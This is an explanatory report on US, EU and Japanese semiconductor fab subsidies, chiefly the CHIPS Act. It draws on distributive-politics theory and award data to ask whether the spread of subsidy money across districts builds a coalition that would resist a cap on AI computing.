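# Semiconductor Fab Subsidies and the Geographic Spread of Their Beneficiaries

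## What fab subsidies are and the claim about their politics

Semiconductor fab subsidies are grants, loans and tax credits that governments give companies to build or enlarge chip factories. The United States, the European Union and Japan have all started large programs since 2021, mostly because they depend heavily on chips from Taiwan and South Korea. The factories and their suppliers are spread across many electoral districts. Some people argue that this spread creates a bipartisan coalition that protects the subsidies and would also fight policies that reduce chip sales, such as a legal limit on the computing power companies may use for AI.

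### Chip factories and what they cost

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin round slices, 300 millimeters across in a modern plant. Machines take each wafer through hundreds of steps, many of them repeated, including laying down thin films, printing circuit patterns with light, etching material away, implanting ions, heating, cleaning, and polishing. Other plants, often in another country, cut the finished wafer into individual chips and package them. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts 1,326 fabs in production worldwide, including research and pilot lines.

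The industry sorts fabs by process node, a number in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The number used to track the size of features on a chip. Below about 14 nanometers it is partly a marketing label, but a smaller number still means a newer and harder process.

Leading-edge chips, which include the processors that run AI, come from the most advanced process in use, today around 3 or 2 nanometers. Only three companies manufacture them, according to the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. One of the three, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, which compute rather than store data. That figure comes from *TSMC Arizona*, an award page from NIST, the agency that runs the US subsidy program.

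Memory chips, which store data, are mostly made in dedicated plants. The OECD found 79 fabs that can make the common kinds, and nearly nine in ten of those make nothing else. Memory fabs are also the biggest. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are planning several that would each process 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, belongs to this part of the industry.

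Mature-node chips come from older processes and go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Far more plants can make them than can make advanced chips. The OECD counted 244 fabs for mature logic alone, against 48 for what it calls advanced logic. About three-quarters of the mature-logic fabs can also make other types of chip, so their owners can change products when the market shifts, which owners of advanced logic fabs mostly can't do.

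A single fab now costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, Quartz reported in July 2026, and machines account for 70% to 80% of the total. The cost of a plant doubled about every four years, from about $4 million in the early 1970s to roughly $14 billion by 2015. The newest machines for printing circuit patterns cost about $380 million each, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet type that leading-edge fabs need. It sold 44 extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2024. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites an estimate by the consulting firm IBS that a fab for 2-nanometer chips would cost around $28 billion, $8 billion more than one for 3-nanometer chips.

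Few firms can raise that kind of money, and having to commit billions before selling a single chip puts off most of those that could. A company that builds while a process is new can charge premium prices for a few years, then keep running the plant after the machines have paid for themselves. A latecomer gets neither advantage. A new 28-nanometer fab, for example, has to compete with Asian fabs whose owners wrote off much of the equipment years ago.

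Location makes the latecomer's position worse. The McKinsey Global Institute found that building a 28-nanometer fab, excluding the machines, costs at least twice as much in the United States and Europe as building an identical one in Taiwan. Fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after builders break ground, while American and European fabs typically take more than 24. Labor explains about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States.

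A subsidy fills this gap. In the same model, a German-style package worth about half of the investment lowers the lifetime average cost of a wafer from about $4,000 to about $3,000, close to the Taiwanese level. The package reduces what the owner pays to build and start up the plant, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy the chips.

### Why governments began to pay

The United States had around 37% of the world's chip fabrication capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Older accounts often give 12%, which was the figure for 2020. American capacity grew by 11% between 2012 and 2022, according to *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, But Challenges Remain*, a press release from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group.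 The country's share fell because other countries built much faster. American companies kept their lead in designing chips and in making the machines for fabs.

That percentage counts a wafer of washing-machine controllers as much as a wafer of AI processors. The dependence was far more extreme for the most advanced chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2024 overview, *The CHIPS Act*, the United States made none of them and Taiwan made about 90%. South Korea holds a comparable position in memory, with roughly twice the capacity of any other economy. Even before the pandemic, American officials feared that a conflict between China and Taiwan would cut off the supply.

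Voters then saw the effects of a chip shortage during the pandemic. Makers of cars, household appliances and consumer electronics stopped production lines (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Shortages in the car and industrial sectors lasted from 2020 to 2023.

Cars and appliances run largely on mature-node chips, while the fear about Taiwan centers on leading-edge ones, so the two worries call for different factories. Congress told the Commerce Department to address both, but about 79% of the American award money went to leading-edge logic and memory projects, based on Congressional Research Service figures. The split has political consequences because a town with a car-chip plant depends on different customers than a town with an AI-chip plant.

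The American program is the CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022. It provides $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for grants and loans, called CHIPS awards, that companies receive as they meet project milestones. A separate tax credit, Section 48D, originally covered 25% of the cost of a plant and now covers 35%.

The European Chips Act came into force in September 2023. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, put the EU's grants at about $47 billion. National governments typically pay the grants as state aid, which the European Commission must approve.

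Japan adopted its chip strategy in 2021. Varadarajan and colleagues put its grants at $17.5 billion as of May 2024.

All three governments are competing with others that never stopped subsidizing fabs. The same report lists $142 billion in Chinese state investment funds and $55 billion in South Korean tax incentives.

### The claim in five links

The political argument is a chain, and each link depends on the ones before it:

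1. The money reaches many places.
2. Those places gain in ways that residents can see, such as construction work, jobs and new suppliers.
3. Their politicians defend the money.
4. The defenders come from both parties, so a change of government does not end the program.
5. The same coalition resists policies that would lower the demand for chips.

Political scientists study the early part of this chain as distributive politics, the politics of programs that benefit particular places while everyone pays. The idea that subsidies create their own defenders is a case of policy feedback, in which a policy already in force creates supporters or opponents who shape its future. A demand-lowering policy, the target in the last link, is a law or rule that would reduce chip purchases, such as a cap on AI computing, a halt to data-center building, or an export ban.

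Whether the money reaches many places depends on how one counts. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, counted more than $770 billion in announced American investments since 2020, across 160 projects in 30 states. LaRocca works for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which has an interest in publicizing such a number, but 30 of 50 states is still a wide spread. The volume of production and investment is much more concentrated. The OECD attributes more than 90% of the planned growth in American wafer capacity to five companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations found the largest investments in a handful of states. NIST's award page for TSMC lists only one of the 435 congressional districts, Arizona's 8th, for three fabs that were to cost more than $65 billion. People in a host district, an electoral district that contains a subsidized fab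 or supplier, may care intensely about chips, but the chain also requires people in many other districts to care at least a little.

*The Political Economy of the CHIPS and Science Act*, a primer from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a Utah research center, says the bipartisan coalition became possible once supporters framed the bill as a way to counter China. If so, the geographic spread of the benefits need not have mattered much. Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different behavior. A legislator who wants a fab in the district should keep defending the money for as long as the fab needs it, while one who wants to beat China may switch to any other tool that looks more effective.

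A politician can also support a fab but oppose its subsidy. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs would bring in factories more effectively. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported that Trump was at TSMC's Arizona site on December 4, 2026, when the company announced another $100 billion for it. The potential total for the site is now $365 billion. A politician's presence at a fab is therefore weak evidence of support for the grants, let alone for anything further down the chain.

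### Why defending demand is a different matter

The first four links concern public money for factories, but the last concerns the market for what the factories make and does not follow from the others.

A fab subsidy affects the supply of chips by making plants cheaper to build, and it doesn't restrict chip buyers. A cap on AI computing reduces demand, so a subsidized plant keeps its grant but loses some of its customers. A senator could consistently vote for both, since wanting fabs at home for fear of a war over Taiwan doesn't give someone a reason to care how many chips go into data centers.

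The cost of the machines still makes a decent economic case for the last link. A fab's owner has paid for most of them before the first sale, so an idle plant loses money quickly. Varadarajan and colleagues argued that new fabs need customers around the world to run full enough to earn a return, and in the same passage they complained about governments restricting where chip companies can sell. Here the industry was already treating support for factories and freedom to sell as one agenda.

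Two American projects are evidence of this. Intel, which has a CHIPS award for its plant in New Albany, Ohio, postponed the opening from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand among its reasons, and later warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. TSMC, which has an award for its Arizona site, reportedly moved the start of mass production at its second fab there from 2028 to 2027, and one of its executives credited demand for AI. Public money helped pay for both projects, but customer demand strongly influenced their schedules. AI is increasingly important to that demand, and LaRocca cites a forecast of up to $2.8 trillion in spending on chips for AI data centers through 2028.

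However, the claim also requires politicians to act on this economic stake, and they might not. A grant produces a building site that a representative can visit, whereas a computing cap would harm a particular plant only indirectly, by reducing orders for AI processors and then slowing the plant's production, perhaps years later. The harm would also be uneven. LaRocca points out that AI servers contain simpler chips as well as processors and memory, so a mature-node plant is not fully insulated, but one that sells mainly to carmakers has much less to lose. The fab-subsidy coalition, made up of the legislators, companies, unions and local governments that defend public money for fabs, might also respond to falling orders by asking for more public money. That request would be easier because the coalition already knows how to make it, and it would leave the cap in place.

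Export controls show that governments can support supply and cut demand at the same time. The first Trump administration restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Biden administration tightened those restrictions while it was making CHIPS awards. Security was a motive for both the subsidies and the controls. A vote for the CHIPS Act therefore doesn't show where a legislator stands on a computing cap. Evidence for the last link has to come from cases in which politicians from host districts had to take a side on a proposed policy that would lower demand.

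## How spreading benefits across districts can build a majority

The idea that a subsidy's beneficiaries will defend it predates fab subsidies. Economists and political scientists worked out its parts between the 1960s and the 1990s, mostly to explain policy on tariffs, public works, pensions and weapons.

### Why a few companies can out-lobby millions of taxpayers

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Scholars before him had often assumed that they would. If a tariff on imported wheat passes, a farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization lobbying for it. His dues alone almost certainly won't decide the vote, so he keeps his money, and other farmers do the same.

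A firm is more likely to pay for lobbying when few others share the gains. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and wins an industry $10 million. In an industry of two equal firms, each gains $5 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign alone. With twenty equal firms, each gains only $500,000, so none would pay for it alone. Firms in a small group can also bargain with each other, because each one notices when another stops paying. In a later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson added that the member with the most at stake tends to bear a disproportionate share of the cost, while smaller members benefit without paying their full share.

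Large groups can still organize if they offer members something that outsiders can't get. Olson's examples include the American Medical Association, which gave doctors journals and help defending against malpractice suits, and unions that made membership a condition of employment. Taxpayers as a group have no similar incentive to organize.

Chipmaking fits the usual argument about concentrated benefits and diffuse costs well. The $39 billion for CHIPS awards comes to roughly $120 per American resident, which is too little for anyone to start a campaign over, while a single chipmaker can receive billions. Five companies account for most of the planned growth in American wafer capacity, so they are few enough to organize. Their suppliers can benefit without doing much of the lobbying.

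Olson argued that an industry is powerful on questions that matter mainly to itself, because it is usually the only organized group involved, but much weaker when a question divides the whole country and other large organizations join in. The National Association of Manufacturers, for example, got about half its money from 5% of its members and still failed to stop measures it opposed. Fab grants are a fairly narrow industry matter, but a national limit on AI computing probably wouldn't be, so Olson's theory gives less reason to expect the chip companies to win that fight.

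### Why a district wants its project to be too big

Olson's argument does not depend on where the companies are. In 1981, the political economists Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen accounted for location with a model in which each electoral district wants a local project and the whole country pays for it through taxes.

Let x be the size of the project, b(x) its benefit to the district and c(x) its cost. The benefit grows with size but each addition is worth less than the last. For the country as a whole, the right size is the one at which a little more would add as much cost as benefit:

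b′(x) = c′(x)

The district pays only its share of the taxes. With n equal districts that share is 1/n, so its representative wants to keep enlarging the project until

b′(x) = c′(x)/n

Suppose each unit of capacity costs 10, and the benefit of one more unit starts at 20 and falls steadily by 1 for each unit built. The efficient size is 10 units. In a country of ten districts, the host district pays a tenth of the cost, or 1 per unit, so it wants 19 units. With 435 districts, as in the US House, it would want almost 20, the point at which more capacity is worth nothing even to the host.

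The original model has another distortion in it. Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"*, restate it by dividing the cost into money spent inside the district, c₁, money spent elsewhere, c₂, and harms that don't show up in the budget, such as higher local prices, c₃. The representative then maximizes

b(x) + c₁(x) − (1/n)[c₁(x) + c₂(x)] − c₃(x)

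c₁ has a plus sign because the representative counts construction wages as a benefit, since they are local income, while an economist would count them as a cost of the plant.

A fab brings less spending to its own district than its total cost suggests. Most of the cost is machines, and much of that money goes to equipment makers in other places, some of them abroad. When a supplier is in the same country, the money becomes local spending in another district. In theory, suppliers matter because this spending gives representatives without a fab something to defend.

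The model predicts that more districts should mean more spending, which political scientists call the "law of 1/n". The evidence for it is poor. *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2022) combined thirty quantitative studies and found no robust effect in either direction. In the 16 studies that compared the size of the lower chamber with spending per person, the average standardized effect was 0.022, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.256 to 0.299. The results varied a lot. There was some support for the law in upper houses and in legislatures with one chamber, but all four studies with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares places just above and just below a cutoff, found that more legislators meant less spending.

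These studies measure total budgets, so they don't directly test whether representatives want an oversized plant in their own district. I expect most do, but the law could still fail because party leaders or budget ceilings limit the total.

### From one plant to a winning package

A district that wants a plant needs other districts' votes to fund it. If ten equal districts split the cost of a plant priced at 100, each pays 10 in tax. If the plant is worth 80 to its host, the host gains 70 and the other nine districts lose 10 each, so a proposal for that plant alone fails by nine votes to one.

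Now six representatives combine their plants in one bill. The bill costs 600, so each of the ten districts pays 60. Each host district receives 80, a net gain of 20, and the six hosts' votes are a majority. The other four districts lose 60 each. In total, the hosts gain 120 and the others lose 240, so the country is 120 worse off.

| Plants in the bill | Tax per district | Net result for each host | Net result for each other district | Net result for the country |
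|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +70 | −10 | −20 |
| 6 | 60 | +20 | −60 | −120 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | −80 | −160 |
| 10 | 100 | −20 | (none) | −200 |

Chari and Cole (1995) explain in *A Contribution to the Theory of Pork Barrel Spending* that, in general, a bill's sponsor needs the votes of only about half the legislature and so considers the costs to only about half the country. In the example, the six hosts bear 60 of every 100 spent, so any plant worth more than 60 to its host can get into a winning bill. Wasteful packages like this one would fail under a unanimity rule.

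The example leaves out national security, which is the main official reason for fab subsidies. Suppose each plant also gives every district a security benefit worth 3. A plant is then worth 110 in total and costs 100, so the package is good for the country, but the four districts without plants still lose 42 each and vote no. They would vote yes only if the security benefit reached 10 per plant for every district, and at that point security alone would justify the bill's full cost, without any local benefits.

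When representatives from districts with no plant or supplier vote for fab subsidies, their reason is probably security, ideology or a trade for something else. Congressional leaders arrange such trades, often by adding local projects to a broad national bill.

### Why nearly every district may get something

Bills that spread benefits across districts often pass with far more than a bare majority, which is odd if each extra plant costs the existing hosts money. Weingast (1979), in *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms*, explained these large majorities by looking at the choice legislators face before they know who will be in the winning group.

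Suppose each plant is worth 120 and costs 100. Under bare-majority politics, six of the ten districts get plants. Each host gains 60 and each outsider loses 60. If every winning group is equally likely, a representative has a 60% chance of being in the winning group, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12. If everyone agrees that all ten districts get plants, each gains 20 for certain. A 2016 set of notes on Weingast's paper generalizes this to a plant with benefit b and cost c, where a representative has probability a of being in the winning group. The expected gain is a(b − c) under majority politics and b − c under a rule that includes everyone. Since a is less than 1, legislators prefer to include everyone if b is greater than c.

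With the original plants, worth 80 each, every district loses 20 under a universal package, 12 on average under the bare-majority gamble, and nothing if no plants are built. Universalism, the political science term for the habit of including everyone, therefore makes sense for projects that are worth their cost, or that legislators believe are.

Fabs are also very large, so it is hard to give every district one. Congress had a similar problem with canals and roads before the Civil War. Wallis and Weingast (2005), in *Equilibrium Impotence*, report that the national government spent $54 million on transport infrastructure between 1787 and 1860, while the states spent $450 million. They argue that Congress could not pass large projects that taxed every district but helped only a minority of them. They found that it could pass small projects in every state.

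Like a canal, a program of a few giant fabs seems to concentrate its benefits in a few districts, whereas small harbor improvements can be spread across many. Under this theory, the program can pass only if suppliers, research money or other spending reach enough districts, or if legislators support it for reasons that have little to do with their districts.

### How a program gains defenders after it passes

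The models so far are about passing a bill, but the claim about fab subsidies is also about what happens afterward. The standard text on this is *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) by the political scientist Paul Pierson, which reviews research on how policies change the politics that follow them.

In the simplest mechanism, a program hands out benefits and the recipients organize to keep them. American Civil War veterans became an organized force after Congress made their pensions more generous, and then they demanded more. A program's details affect who organizes. In the 1930s, Swedish farm policy helped unite small farmers with urban workers, while American farm policy mobilized better-off farmers who often worked against urban liberals.

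Pierson also described lock-in, in which a policy leads people to make commitments that then make the policy harder to reverse. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired. A switch to private accounts would have forced one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own, which helps explain why President Reagan could not restructure the pension system.

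A finished fab doesn't depend on the grant program the way a retiree depends on a pension. As long as the fab has customers, its owner will usually keep running it whether or not Congress funds another round. The lock-in created by such enormous commitments might therefore give chipmakers a stronger interest in demand than in future grants, unless they plan to expand.

A policy can also mobilize the people it hurts. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulations that applied across many industries at once, and executives who had seldom worked together built or revived organizations to fight them. A cap on AI computing could likewise unite chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers against it. Such a coalition could form without fab subsidies, so its existence would be poor evidence that the subsidies had created it.

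Many programs never acquire strong defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, argue that whether a program does depends on its design, on what politicians and organized groups want, and on changing political conditions. Medicare, the American health program for older people, became extremely popular. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many special tax breaks, did not last, even though the same party kept the White House. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

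Opponents can also undermine a program without repealing it, by denying it money or passing another law that makes it irrelevant. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan showing that laws are more likely to survive in their original form if they passed under unified government, when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Geographic spread is at most one of several influences on whether a law survives, and it was not enough to protect the clean-energy tax credits.

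### Do defense contracts change votes?

American defense spending offers the longest test of whether spreading benefits across districts can build a majority. The Pentagon buys from companies in many districts, and Congress votes on individual weapons. Complaints about local interests are common. Davis's *Politics and Defense Capabilities* opens with Senator John McCain's remark that Congress may be the greatest obstacle to modernizing the military.

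Representatives from districts with many defense contracts tend to support defense spending, but the contracts may not be the reason. Their voters may be hawkish, they may be hawkish themselves, or they may have worked to bring the contracts home. Researchers therefore try to control for a representative's general political views and test whether local contracts still predict the vote.

In 1990, James Lindsay examined congressional votes on strategic weapons, such as nuclear missiles and bombers. He found that members' general policy views explained the votes far better than the money a weapon brought to their constituents, which had at most a marginal effect. In his 1991 book, *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting*, Kenneth Mayer similarly concluded that contracts and subcontracts for major weapons in a district had little influence on how its representative voted.

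These results cast doubt on the argument that spreading fab benefits across districts wins votes, since weapons makers have spread their subcontracts widely and advertised the fact to Congress. If that strategy rarely changes votes on a bomber, a few chip suppliers in a district may not change many votes either.

Public opinion seems to matter more. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) compared House votes in the first year of Reagan's defense buildup with constituents' views on defense spending during the 1980 campaign. Representatives whose constituents wanted more spending voted for more. Bartels estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, about 10%, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal year 1982. The effect was mostly independent of whether the seat had changed parties or was closely contested. Local defense jobs may have shaped some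 of those opinions, but the study is a good reason to check what voters think about China and Taiwan before attributing a representative's vote to a fab in the district.

Part of the theory could still be right despite the weak results for contracts. Most members already have firm views on a controversial missile, so a contract can change few votes. A subcontract may be too small to matter. A dollar of subcontracts also helps the local economy considerably less than a dollar paid to a main contractor, partly because subcontracting relationships are less stable. And spreading contracts across districts might discourage leaders from trying to cancel a weapon in the first place. This last explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the absence of conflict it predicts would also occur if nobody wanted to cancel the program.

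Members of Congress fought military base closures so persistently that, starting in 1988, Congress handed the choice of bases to independent commissions. When a base is on a closure list, everyone in town knows what will happen to it, whereas a vote to buy fewer missiles rarely has such an obvious effect on a firm that makes one component.

### What voters have to be able to see

The difference between a base and a component supplier fits a theory by the political scientist Douglas Arnold, which Pierson uses to explain when ordinary voters respond to a policy. Voters must notice an effect and be able to trace it to a government action, and then to a politician they can reward or punish. They notice benefits more easily when they arrive as a single package in one place, and when the people affected already talk to each other, as neighbors or coworkers do. Every extra step between a law and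 its effect makes a political response less likely.

A large fab should be easy to notice, but credit for it is harder to assign because a governor, two senators, a representative and a president may all claim it, and some of them may have left office before the plant opens. Chen (2010) points out that models of local spending usually assume legislators can win votes by claiming credit for projects, even though members of two chambers often have to share that credit. Credit is even harder to assign at suppliers, where workers may not know that an order came from a subsidized fab, let alone who voted for the subsidy.

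Pierson notes that tax breaks attract little attention because legislatures don't review them every year. This suggests that the Section 48D credit could last for years without a broad coalition, because few people have a reason to bring it up. CHIPS awards, by contrast, come with announcements and ceremonies, which help politicians claim credit but also give opponents something to attack.

For people to defend a benefit, they also have to recognize a threat to it. People in a town with a half-built fab can easily see the threat in canceling its grant. A limit on AI computing would harm them indirectly and after a delay, by which time a recession or a competitor's better chip could explain the lost work just as well. Companies can tell workers and local officials that a proposed law puts their plant at risk. Politicians from host districts may be more likely to act on such a warning if someone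 has organized the plant's workers.

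## Where the CHIPS Act money went

The Commerce Department awarded CHIPS Act money to companies that competed for it, so the money's geographic spread depended on where companies wanted to build and which of them Commerce chose to support. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, contains no quota or formula for dividing the money among states, congressional districts or other regions.

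### From choosing a site to getting paid

Brookings' *Sizing and seizing Washington's $40 billion down payment on place-based industrial policy*, a think-tank study of awards through September 2024, points out that companies chose the sites. Some did so before Congress passed the act in 2022. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, and Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, that November. TSMC was already building its first Arizona fab when the act passed. The representatives of these places therefore had good reason to expect a share of the money when they voted. Weingast's explanation of why legislators include everyone fits this program poorly, because it assumes that they don't yet know who will be in the winning group.

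States bid for the plants with their own incentives. Congress required that a state or local government offer a company an incentive before it could qualify for CHIPS Act money. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a job-training grant or a concession on land could count, so the requirement was easy to meet.

States that already had a chip industry were much better placed to bid. *Preliminary Findings from State Interviews on Implementation of the CHIPS + Science Act* (2023), by the Center for Regional Economic Competitiveness and The Pew Charitable Trusts, describes Texas, where the industry dates to the early 1950s and local officials know what permits and infrastructure a fab needs. Texas set up a task force in 2021 to prepare for the federal program. It later created a $698 million fund for chip investment and set aside another $644 million for university programs. The two nonprofits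 found that many states without that history might not think some of the federal money worth pursuing.

The Commerce Department accepted applications for fabs, packaging plants and large supplier projects from February 2023 to June 2024. It received 103, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Officials weighed six criteria and gave the most weight to economic and national security. The others were commercial viability, financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans and broader benefits such as community investment. To judge commercial viability, officials looked at advance orders and market demand, so a company's prospects of selling its chips already counted in the decision to subsidize it. GAO drew this account largely from the department's own documents, which would probably not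 record any political pressure.

The Commerce Department had to fund both advanced and mature nodes, and Congress authorized $2 billion specifically for mature ones. In 2024 Congress also set aside $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to supply leading-edge chips to the military and intelligence agencies. The award totals below exclude that program.

The rules about place were weaker. A company could not use the money to move an existing plant to another part of the country unless the move was in the national interest. Commerce could, but did not have to, consider whether the state or local government behind a bid had already benefited from an earlier award. This was the closest thing in the statute to a rule for spreading the money around.

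The Commerce Department wanted at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs, meaning compact areas with several big plants, skilled workers and nearby suppliers. Fabs gain from sharing workers and suppliers, so it made sense for officials to prefer a few strong clusters to a thin spread across the country. A legislator trying to build the widest possible coalition would have distributed the subsidies among more places.

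Commerce signed a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms with each applicant it thought likely to succeed. Officials then checked the company's finances, customers and plans, and negotiated a final award. They tried to set the amount just high enough for the company to go ahead, after counting the Section 48D credit and any state and local aid. The awards covered 4.6% to 38.8% of a project's expected capital cost, with a median of 14.2%. Congress limited federal investment in any one project to $3 billion unless the president certified that a larger amount was necessary.

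The awards took a long time. Commerce signed its first preliminary terms in December 2023, with the defense company BAE Systems, and announced its first final award in September 2024, to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota. Despite many earlier announcements, only Polar had a final award when Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Commerce announced the other 18 final awards between November 15, 2024, and January 17, 2025, before he took office.

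Payment is slow because companies spend their own money first, and the Commerce Department reimburses them after they prove that they have reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. The 40 projects had 161 milestones in total, running to October 2033. Commerce can demand money back if a company misses certain deadlines.

By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Intel received $7.9 billion, largely because it had renegotiated its award in exchange for a government stake in the company. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of the grants they were due. They will need the Commerce Department's cooperation for years, even if they never ask Congress for more money. Each applicant had to show that it could sustain its plant without further support from the program.

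### Four companies with most of the money

By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service counts 40 projects by that date, although GAO dates two of them to June 2025.

TSMC has $11.6 billion of the CHIPS Act grants and loans, Intel $7.9 billion, Micron $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion. Together they have 84% of the total. Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries come next with about $1.6 billion each.

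Economists often summarize this kind of concentration with an effective number. If sᵢ is company i's share of the money, the effective number of recipients is

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

N is 1 divided by the sum of the companies' squared shares. Squaring gives larger shares more weight. N would be 19 if all 19 companies had equal shares and 1 if one company had everything. For the CHIPS awards, TSMC's 32% share adds 0.102 to the sum, Intel's 22% adds 0.047, Micron's 17% adds 0.029 and Samsung's 13% adds 0.017. The other 15 companies together add 0.005. The sum is about 0.20, so N is 5.0.

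The program is about as concentrated as one that gave equal amounts to five companies. TSMC's total includes a $5 billion loan, which is worth less than a grant of the same size because TSMC has to repay it. Without the loans, the effective number of companies rises only slightly, to 5.5.

Firms this few and this large are the kind that Olson expected to organize, but they don't supply many votes.

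### States and districts

The 40 projects are in 19 states. The amounts below are totals from the site-by-site list that GAO published for July 2025. They include loans but leave out about $300 million for training workers, some of which isn't tied to a particular state.

| State | Projects | Grants and loans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 7 | $15.8 billion | 44% |
| Texas | 7 | $6.0 billion | 17% |
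| New York | 6 | $4.9 billion | 14% |
| Idaho | 2 | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| Oregon | 2 | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| Ohio | 1 | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| Indiana | 1 | $950 million | 3% |
| Utah | 1 | $700 million | 2% |
| New Mexico | 2 | $524 million | 1% |
| Ten other states | 11 | $1.1 billion | 3% |

The effective number of states receiving money is 4.0, or 4.9 without the loans. Arizona's funding comes to about $2,000 per resident. California, which has 52 of the 435 House seats, had one project worth $40 million, or about a dollar per resident, and Florida had none.

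The money is more concentrated within states. GAO lists awards in 28 towns or counties, and five of them (Phoenix, Taylor, Chandler, Clay and Boise) account for 71% of the money. TSMC's fabs in Arizona's 8th congressional district alone account for 32%.

The 28 places with awarded projects are in at most about 28 congressional districts, or 6% of the House, far fewer than the 218 needed for a majority. More districts have some stake, because many workers commute from neighboring districts and awarded plants buy from suppliers that have no award themselves.

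The program has better prospects in the Senate, because a state with one small plant has as many senators as Arizona. The 19 states that received awards elect 38 senators, though Missouri's two may not fight hard for a program that gave their state $20 million.

Of the 19 states with awards, Donald Trump won ten in 2024 and Kamala Harris won nine. The ten Trump states have 78% of the money. However, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia, Michigan and Pennsylvania in 2020, and the states he won that year have 67% of the money. Arizona accounts for nearly all of the difference, so which party's states got more depends mostly on how Arizona voted.

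Brookings ranked the country's labor markets by economic distress and found no CHIPS semiconductor awards in the most distressed fifth, although some markets with awards contain distressed communities. The CHIPS program had no provision encouraging companies to build in distressed areas. Some battery and clean-energy programs from the same period had one, and a larger share of their money went to those areas.

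### How small awards widen the map

TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung have projects in eight of the 19 states. The other 15 companies account for the remaining 11 states but only 7% of the money. Nine of those 15 have awards below $150 million each, which add up to $531 million, or 1.5% of the total. They are the only recipients in six states: California, Colorado, Georgia, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania.

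Some of the nine are suppliers. Entegris, which makes filters and wafer carriers, has $77 million for Colorado Springs, and Absolics has $75 million for a plant in Georgia that will make substrates, the base layers used in chip packaging. Others make specialized chips. BAE's plant in New Hampshire supplies the F-35 fighter jet, and Rocket Lab makes solar cells for spacecraft in New Mexico. They would gain little from a boom in AI data centers, and a cap on AI computing would probably do little direct harm to most of them.

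Most of the money was never going to reach such firms. About 95% of the incentives went to chip fabrication, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a note by Borges, Deng and Heng from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Commerce planned a separate route for small suppliers. In September 2023 it invited applications for materials and equipment projects costing less than $300 million, with about $500 million on offer. By July 2025 it had made no awards under that invitation. It reopened the competition in October 2025 to materials and equipment projects of any size.

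The first seven awards by that route went to three companies that process minerals and metals or make magnets. These awards account for most of the program's recent growth. By July 15, 2026, Commerce had made awards to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO. The additions bring the number of states to 23, and the minerals and magnet projects account for all four new ones (North Carolina, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee). The program therefore reached more states partly by funding projects less closely tied to chips. Their materials may be useful to chipmakers, but a magnet plant's future depends much less on chip orders than a fab's does.

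The Congressional Research Service listed 12 smaller chip companies that had signed preliminary terms but had no publicly recorded final award in June 2026. Their proposed awards total about $1.6 billion, including $750 million for Wolfspeed, which makes power chips. Seven of the 12 were due $70 million or less. Rogue Valley Microdevices was due $6.7 million toward a plant in Palm Bay, Florida, about a thousandth of TSMC's award. That would have added Florida, which has 28 House seats, to the states with awards.

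Public records seem to lag a little. GAO, which had access to Commerce's files, lists final awards for two of the 12 companies: Bosch, with $225 million for a plant in California, and Powerex, with $3 million for one in Pennsylvania. It lists none for the other ten. Every company with a final award by January 2025 got it within a year of signing preliminary terms, and all those still waiting had signed more than a year earlier.

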